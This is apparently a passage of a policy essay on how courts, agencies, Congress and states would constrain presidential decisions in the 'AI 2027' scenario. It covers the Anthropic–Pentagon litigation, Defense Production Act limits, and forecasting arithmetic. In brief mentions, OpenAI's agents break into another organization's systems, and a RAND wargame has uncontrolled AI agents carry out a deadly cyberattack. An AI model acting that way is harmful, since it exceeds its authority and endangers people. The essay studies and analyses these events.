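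In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so it could withhold a function that the Pentagon wants. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, but CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

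Both results could stand because each court ruled on a different legal act. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motive as well as about definitions. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which the First Amendment does not protect. Even a forecaster who knew all the facts in March would have needed to know which judges would hear the case to predict the outcome.

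Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the rulings it let stand.

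### What the lawsuits changed

Trump posted his instruction to stop using Anthropic's products on the afternoon of Friday 27 February. Lin found that eight agencies, including Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security, issued orders to comply, most of them within hours. Five others, including Commerce and NASA, took only interim steps. This is some of the best evidence for a president-centred picture, but the task was easy, since an agency can block a chatbot much faster than it can design a test for one.

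Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's post. The administration complied with it, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece critical of the Pentagon. But the injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 Act, which the Washington judges refused to suspend. In their 8 April order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

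The lawsuits also changed the policy before any judge ruled. Hegseth had posted that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That ban did not fit the statute, so government lawyers had to defend a narrower position in court. They conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and in some circumstances even to write software for a national-security system, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

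Still, Anthropic lost business that the injunction could not bring back. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. This fits Moe and Howell's point about presidents who act first, since Trump and Hegseth got part of what they wanted while the case was pending. Lin could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and could not make the government buy Claude or accept the company's two restrictions.

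### Congress and the Anthropic designation

Congress can refuse to fund a policy or pass a law against it. It did neither in the Anthropic dispute, where its main influence came from the wording of statutes it had already passed. The word "adversary" in Section 3252 helped Anthropic win in court in San Francisco, while the absence of that word from the 2018 definition helped the Pentagon win in Washington.

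Section 3252 also requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees and explain why milder measures would not work. Hegseth sent the letters but left out that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. Lin counted the omission against the Pentagon anyway. The requirement therefore had an effect only because Anthropic sued.

Congress has left other military uses of AI largely to the executive. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that a Pentagon directive, not a statute, requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can change the requirement. The Pentagon also negotiated its agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, without congressional oversight. In *AI 2027*, Congress's subpoenas lead to nothing, and the Anthropic case gives little reason to call that unrealistic.

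### The order against state AI laws

Congress has had more effect by refusing to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar ban out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the subject instead. A photograph published by Denford and colleagues shows Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, watching him sign it.

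Trump's order could direct only the federal government. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

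None of this repealed a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an executive order has that effect only if it rests on power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president. An agency can override a state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. The threat to withhold money is similarly limited, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants to states. The order could still discourage legislators in a poorer state from passing a law that might cost the state broadband money.

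The largest states went ahead with their AI laws after the order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect three weeks later, on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all of them must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A broader Texas law took effect on the same day. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, in December 2025, after the order, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

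California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into another organization's systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. Trump had responded to the same incident with a voluntary accord.

A state can therefore regulate an AI company when the president prefers not to. If California wins an order changing how OpenAI tests its agents, OpenAI will have to obey it whatever the White House thinks. The Justice Department could take OpenAI's side, but it would need a federal statute or a constitutional rule that defeats the state's claims. But California sued about four months after the incident, and a trial could take years. The state also has no power over what the federal government does with AI. If the Pentagon ran OpenBrain's project directly,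 California could do much less about it than if a private company ran it.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

In *AI 2027*, the courts' best opportunity to redirect the executive comes in November 2027, when the president uses the Defense Production Act to close five companies' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders comply. If even one refused, a judge would have to decide whether the Act authorized the president's order.

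The Act gives the president two relevant powers. One is to put government orders first. A company that receives a "rated" order must accept it and fill it before its other orders, at its normal price. A contractor can pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so OpenBrain, as a Pentagon contractor, could place rated orders with rivals for time on their chips.

The other power is to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary for national defence. To control the general distribution of something in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. AI chips might well qualify in 2027. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president could use these powers to monopolize computing power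 for a government project, which would in effect ban large training runs elsewhere. She says a literal reading appears to allow this, but notes that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Even on that reading, using a rival's chips is different from owning them. The Act once let the president requisition property outright, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, so a forced sale of data centres to OpenBrain would go beyond what the surviving text plainly covers. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a factory that refuses certain military orders, but it concerns goods for the armed forces' exclusive use, and a general-purpose AI model fits that description poorly.

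In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Act much less forcefully, to make AI developers report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of that week in favour of the supply-chain designation. No court has yet ruled on whether the government can use the Act to force an AI company to hand over a model or its computing power.

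### The limit from Youngstown

The leading case on such seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but the government called that procedure too cumbersome and relied on the president's general constitutional powers.

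The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that an order to seize property must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that this one rested on neither. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. On Jackson's test, different parts of the plan in *AI 2027* would fare differently:

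| Order to a rival company | Basis in the Defense Production Act | Likely strength in court |
|---|---|---|
| Fill OpenBrain's rated orders for computing time | Explicit power to put orders first | Strong |
| Stop training advanced models so that OpenBrain can use the chips | Allocation power, read broadly | Uncertain |
| Sell the chips or data centres to OpenBrain | None that clearly applies since 1953 | Weak |
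| Merge its research staff into OpenBrain | None, though the Act can shield voluntary agreements from antitrust law | Weak unless the company agrees |

Companies cannot defeat a president in court merely by citing *Youngstown*. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Presidents have more control over what their own agencies buy than over what private companies own, so a rival fighting a forced sale would have a better argument than Anthropic did.

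A court can also block a president's order by ruling against the officials who carry it out. Lin directed her relief at the agencies carrying out Trump's order, just as the steel companies had sued Sawyer and not Truman. A president who wanted to move computing power would need department heads to sign the orders, and a court could forbid them to sign.

### Paying for the computing power

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. A rival in *AI 2027* that refused to sell could claim the full value of its chips and perhaps of the buildings that house them.

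The government could owe an enormous amount in compensation. If the transferred computing power had a market value of $400 billion, an invented figure, the government would owe more than four times the potential value of all the federal AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted in 2026. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, so only Congress can authorize one. On his view, the president would need Congress's support from the start.

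The duty to pay would do little to slow a seizure that Congress had authorized. Courts usually let the government take the property and leave the owner to seek payment afterwards in a separate court, where a case can last years. A standing fund pays the resulting judgments without a new vote in Congress. A rival that wanted its chips back in 2027 would therefore have to argue that the president had no authority to take them.

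Closing the rivals' projects might cost the government nothing. During the Second World War it ordered gold mines to shut so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, so the government owed the owners no compensation. By analogy, an order to stop training advanced models could cost the government much less than an order to hand the machines to OpenBrain, although it would hurt the rivals nearly as much.

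### Whether a court would rule in time

Defenders of *AI 2027* can accept all of this and still argue that the judges would rule too late. OpenBrain needs the extra computing power for about three months, from when the president acts in November 2027 until February 2028, when it has regained its lead over DeepCent. The table compares that period with how long courts took in the two real cases.

| Step | Government's action | Court's decision | Days |
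|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills: first injunction | 8 April 1952 | 29 April 1952 | 21 |
| Steel mills: Supreme Court ruling | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 |
| Anthropic in San Francisco: first injunction | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 |
| Anthropic in Washington: emergency request refused | 3 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 36 |
| Anthropic in San Francisco: ruling | 27 February 2026 | 27 August 2026 | 181 |
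| Anthropic in Washington: ruling | 3 March 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 206 |

A trial judge could stop the transfer within three or four weeks, well before February, or within days if a company shows that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair. But an appeals court may suspend an early injunction. In the steel case, an appeals court did so a day after the judge issued the injunction, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled. A similar suspension in *AI 2027* would give OpenBrain its rivals' chips for nearly two of the three months. Rulings that took about six or seven months, as the Anthropic rulings did, would come after the outcome was settled.

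OpenBrain moves so fast that even a short delay matters. By September 2027 it makes about a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. At that pace, 27 days would bring almost four years' worth and 206 days would bring 29. The slowdown ending is less extreme, because OpenBrain has shut down its most dangerous AI, but a ruling still could not undo what the company learned in the meantime. Even if a judge returned a data centre to its owner, OpenBrain's models would keep the effects of having been trained there.

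Judges might also be reluctant to intervene. The Washington panel in the Anthropic case deferred to the Pentagon on national security and was unwilling to interfere during a war. If a president told the court, probably in a closed hearing, that China was about to overtake the United States in superintelligence, the argument for deference would be stronger than Hegseth's was over two contract terms.

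The steel case is the best reply to this. The country was at war in 1952, and the Court still ruled against the president in under eight weeks. The judges in Washington deferred to Hegseth's judgement about a risk that a statute told him to assess, but no statute authorised Truman to seize the mills. A president who forced a sale of data centres in 2027 would be closer to Truman's position. But the justices of 2027 might be more sympathetic to presidential power than those of 1952. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* took a broad view of the president's authority over officials, although that case did not concern private property.

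Much also depends on how many companies sue. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has limited injunctions mostly to the parties that ask for them, so one company's victory might leave the others' chips with OpenBrain. In *AI 2027* the transfer raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. If the five rivals contribute equally, each gives up six percentage points. If two of them won their suits, OpenBrain would have 38%, which is nearly four times DeepCent's share instead of five times. If three won, it would have 32%. These victories would delay OpenBrain's recovery but not necessarily prevent it.

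The scenario's company leaders might have good reason not to sue, since Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly Commerce can restrict a company's products. But suing one part of the government did not end Anthropic's relations with the rest. Anthropic's chief executive discussed Mythos at the White House on 17 April 2026, five weeks after the company went to court, and the company called the talks "productive and constructive". A rival could similarly sue over its data centres while negotiating a better price for them.

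A careful White House would probably avoid the forced sale. It could have OpenBrain place rated orders for its rivals' computing time. The president would then have a clear statute to rely on, and the rivals would receive their normal rates. They would also keep their data centres and could dispute each order, so OpenBrain would get the computing power more slowly than in the story, but a judge would have less reason to take it away.

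## How a divided government changes a forecast

The forced transfer of computing power in *AI 2027* shows how the single-actor assumption can change a forecast. If the president's order is enough to move the chips, a forecaster only has to estimate whether the president will give it. But if agencies, judges and companies can also affect the transfer, the forecaster has to estimate what each of them will do as well.

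### A plan that needs every step

The transfer would raise OpenBrain's share of computing power from 20% to 50%. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The president orders the transfer | 80% | 80% |
| Agencies produce a workable order in time | 70% | 56% |
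| No court halts it | 60% | 34% |
| The companies hand over working control | 80% | 27% |

The court step gets the lowest figure because the Defense Production Act no longer clearly allows a forced sale. The last step is separate because a company could hand over its data centres without the engineers and software that keep them running.

The whole plan has a 27% chance of success, so OpenBrain's expected share is 0.27 × 50% + 0.73 × 20%, or about 28%. A forecaster who thinks the president's order is enough would use 80% instead of 27% and get 44%. These are averages, since OpenBrain ends up with either 20% or 50% in this example. Counting all four steps instead of only the president's order changes the transfer from likely to unlikely.

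Success, at 27%, is still more likely than any single way of failing, but failure of some kind is nearly three times as likely as success.

Making the president certain to give the order would raise the plan's chance only from 27% to 34%, while a statute that removed all the legal doubt would raise it to 45%. Anyone who wanted this option to exist in 2027 would therefore do better to start with Congress.

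Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is, because forecasters may list the ways it might fail and forget the substitutes. If the forced sale failed, the White House could still have OpenBrain place priority orders for its rivals' computing time. If those orders had a 50% chance of bringing OpenBrain's share to 35%, the expected share would be about 34% instead of 28%.

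An emergency could also raise several of the probabilities at once. If news of a Chinese breakthrough raised those of the four steps to 95%, 90%, 80% and 90%, the plan would have a 62% chance of succeeding. The estimates should therefore describe the circumstances in which a president would give such an order, not ordinary conditions. But the months after Anthropic announced Mythos are a reason not to assume that alarm makes every step more likely.

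How much this matters to the rest of the story depends on what the transfer changes. The effect on the final forecast is:

(chance with one decision-maker − chance with several) × (difference that success makes)

For example, humans might have a 60% chance of keeping control of AI if OpenBrain gets the computing power and a 30% chance if it does not. Modelling all four steps then lowers their overall chance by 0.53 × 30, or about 16 percentage points. If the computing power raised their chance only from 30% to 32%, modelling the steps would lower the overall chance by about one point, and a forecaster could reasonably skip it.

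### A step that any office can take alone

Division makes an action more likely when only one office is needed to take it, as with Commerce's export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. The size of the effect depends on how much the offices' decisions tend to match. Commerce might be able to restrict a leading AI company through export controls, the Pentagon through procurement, and the Federal Trade Commission and California through separate lawsuits. As another illustration, each of the four might have a 25% chance of doing so within six months.

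If four offices each have a 25% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If they always decide alike, it is 25%, the same as a forecaster would get by treating them as one actor.

If the offices always decide alike, the company faces either four restrictions or none. If they decide independently, it has a 42% chance of facing exactly one and a 26% chance of facing two or more, possibly with conflicting terms. The expected number of restrictions is one in both cases.

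Real offices fall somewhere between always deciding alike and always deciding independently. If they decided alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance of at least one restriction would be about 47%.

The single-actor assumption therefore makes the transfer look too likely and a restriction too unlikely. A forecaster cannot correct both errors by making the government slower or weaker in every respect. None of the fourteen government decisions in *AI 2027* is a restriction that one department imposes on its own initiative, although division makes such actions more likely.

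### Who plays the government in a wargame

Scenario writers often test their ideas in tabletop exercises, whose designers have to decide who plays the US government. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on facilitators' experience of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, which simulates a race between states (the United States and China) and between developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. This setup suits a study of how countries and companies compete, but a fight like the one between the Treasury and Commerce secretaries over chips could occur only as a disagreement among the people playing the American side.

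Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI system in an exercise run by the *AI 2027* team. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each 30-minute round stood for a few months.

The length of a round affects the result as much as the number of government players does. Agencies had 60 days to design Trump's testing scheme, which would fit inside a single round, so a player who ordered such a scheme could have it by the next turn. The real agencies had published nothing after four months. Slow agencies have no effect on the game unless the facilitator delays an order.

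An exercise from RAND, a research organization, divides the government among many more players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the two-hour exercise, in which 10 to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their assigned jobs but do not have to imitate anyone who has held them. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

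The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. In the first half, the players advised preparing for conflict in places like the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, and seeking China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was.

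The United States could not easily do both, so departments with different guesses about the culprit could undermine each other even if they had no rivalry and wanted the same thing. The players looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also doubted that the government could shut down the dangerous machines, because it would need help from the companies that make and run them.

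This format is much closer to Allison's bureaucratic politics model than a game with one player per country is. But it ends when the committee advises the president, so nobody has to carry out the advice. The companion report *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of another scenario in the series, and that scenario also ends with a recommendation to the president.

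A designer could easily add the missing stage. After the president decides, the facilitator could roll a ten-sided die for each office that has to act. For the transfer of computing power, the agencies would succeed on a 7 or lower, and the order would survive in court on a 6 or lower. The players would then have to prepare for their own government's failures as well as for China's moves. The probabilities would still be guesses, but everyone at the table could see and debate them.

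### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also uses scenarios to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Being unable to write one is a serious warning sign, but writing one does not prove that the policy is good.

The method helped the team find a gap in *AI 2040* while writing it. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, but much of the technology for checking such a deal did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which also changed the policies they considered urgent.

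A central question in scenario scrutiny is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor in the scenario passes up an obvious advantage, the writer should explain why. The AI Futures Project thinks its tabletop exercises help test for this, because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role.

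A forecast depends on who counts as an actor. The AI Futures Project gives the US government, the companies and the Chinese Communist Party as examples of actors. If the US government is one actor, the writer only has to check that a policy serves American interests. A story in which Commerce blacklists a chip smuggler the day after the president approves it would pass that check. If Commerce is a separate actor, the writer also has to ask whether the secretary wants the listing and what he would lose by delaying it. In 2026 those questions would have pointed to the months of delay over Megaspeed.

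One reader raised a different objection in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post: the equilibrium test fails for people like Trump. The reader cited tariffs and incoherent export controls as policies that seemed to follow ego or whim rather than the interests of any nation or large group. The project replied that the test is only a sanity check. A plan that works only if a major actor behaves against its incentives has a weakness, but its author can still argue that the actor probably will behave that way.

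Some of the incoherence in US chip policy might arise because Treasury and Commerce are each pursuing a sensible goal and take turns winning. A forecaster who attributes it to the president's whims would expect it to end with the next president, but it could continue because the same departments would still be there.

Another reader observed that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can override whom, and who complies without being forced. On this view, many scenarios fail because the government they imply could not exist, even if the policy is sound. The reader wanted writers to model who can act, when, and what they would lose by acting.

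The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. Writing a detailed story can make the writer overconfident about parts that are still vague, and people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it vividly. Probabilities are also awkward to state in a story, as in the project's example of the United States nationalizing advanced AI "with 38% probability".

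### What counts as a government-led project

Forecasters can avoid that awkwardness by estimating probabilities directly. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy did this for the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They assumed the system would appear in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated how likely a government-led project was to build and acquire it.

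The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The organizers then showed participants how many of 35 past innovations the government had led. It had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the historical advances in AI, and giving equal weight to all five categories produced an estimate of 59%. Most participants then raised their estimates slightly.

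The 34% consists of several kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The merged project in *AI 2027* would fit best in the first row, which includes combining several laboratories into one. The participants considered obstacles inside the government. Four said the government might be too slow to start a project in time, and some mentioned that Congress would have to provide the money. One thought a consortium was more likely than the alternatives partly because it might need only coordination, not new spending. The 34% therefore already includes some allowance for a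 divided government, and lowering it again for the same obstacles would count them twice.

The workshop called a project "government-led" if the US government decided whether to start or stop developing the AI and acquired the finished model. "The US government" could mean a federal agency, Congress, the president or any combination of these. This definition works well for a forecasting question, which needs a clear yes or no, but it doesn't specify which office decides or whether the others agree.

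*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives two examples of government involvement that would not by themselves make a project "government-led". In one, the White House can stop a company's training run but never gets the model. In the other, the government has no role in training, but a law requires the company to hand over a copy of certain models. A combination of the two could make the project "government-led". The White House might then control the training while the Pentagon held the model, and the project would still be "government-led" even if the White House and the Pentagon wanted opposite things.

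The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is also hard to classify. Company leaders and government officials both sit on it, and it decides by vote. If the officials split and the company leaders' votes settled the matter, it would be odd to say the government had decided, even though the White House insisted on the committee.

The workshop asked one question about divisions within the government, which was who would make most of the decisions in a government-led project. Participants gave the Pentagon or an intelligence agency a 46% chance and a civilian agency such as the Energy Department 54%. Combined with the 34% chance of a government-led project, this gives roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project and an 18% chance of a civilian one. A forecast that "the government takes over the project" therefore leaves out which kind of agency would be in charge, and the participants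 were almost evenly divided on that.

### Five questions for each decision

Writers and readers can check how a scenario treats the government by asking five questions about each important decision:

1. Which office signs the order or contract?
2. What legal authority does it have?
3. Who can block or delay it?
4. How long would it take to have an effect?
5. Does the plot survive if the answer is no, or comes months later?

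The table applies them to four decisions in *AI 2027*. The delays are rough judgements, based where possible on the events of 2026.

| Decision | Office | Authority | Who can block or delay it | Delay | Does the plot survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten chip exports, August 2027 | Commerce | Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce secretary; chip companies that persuade the president | Ten days to six months | Yes, though DeepCent stays closer |
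| Wiretap OpenBrain's staff, August 2027 | FBI | Warrant from a judge | The judge | Days or weeks | Yes, though the last Chinese spy works for longer |
| Create the Oversight Committee, October 2027 | Pentagon | Change to OpenBrain's contract | OpenBrain, by refusing | Weeks, if OpenBrain agrees | No, because the committee's vote decides the ending |
| Transfer rivals' computing power, November 2027 | A department head acting for the president | Defense Production Act, doubtful for a forced sale | Courts; the five companies | Weeks, or many months if a court halts it | Probably not, because OpenBrain might not regain its lead |

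A slow export rule or a refused warrant would change some details of the story, so the writer can leave those decisions simple. The Oversight Committee and the transfer deserve much more attention. In the story, OpenBrain agrees to the committee, and it would be worth explaining why a company with the president's support gives up so much control.

The first question is sometimes difficult because the government itself has not settled the answer, as with the testing of AI models in 2026.

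Each actor added to a forecast requires another estimate that could be wrong. If each of the four estimates for the transfer could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. The president-only estimate would range from 70% to 90%, but it looks more precise only because it leaves out three ways the plan could fail. However, a forecaster who guessed badly about the agencies and the courts could do worse than one who ignored them, particularly if the president turned out to dominate both.

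The number of possible stories also grows quickly. An order with four steps can fail at any one of them or succeed, which makes five outcomes. Six such orders can turn out in 15,625 (5⁶) ways. Nobody can write a story for each, and a forecast that tried to cover them all would be open to Bendor and Hammond's complaint about Allison's bureaucratic model, that it explains everything and predicts little.

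A forecaster can limit the problem by leaving out any office that would barely change the result. A fifth office with a 95% chance of going along with the transfer would lower the plan's chance from 27% to 26%, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about the courts. For decisions several years away, estimating how often departments have carried out similar orders on time may also work better than guessing the opinions of officials who haven't been appointed yet. Some workshop participants pointed out that the 2028 and 2032 elections make such guesses especially uncertain.

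Estimates like these need regular revision. By the time Daniel Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2040* on a Lawfare podcast, he had changed his view of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A. A writer who keeps the answers to the five questions in a footnote or separate box, as *AI 2027* does with its technical assumptions, can update them without rewriting the story.
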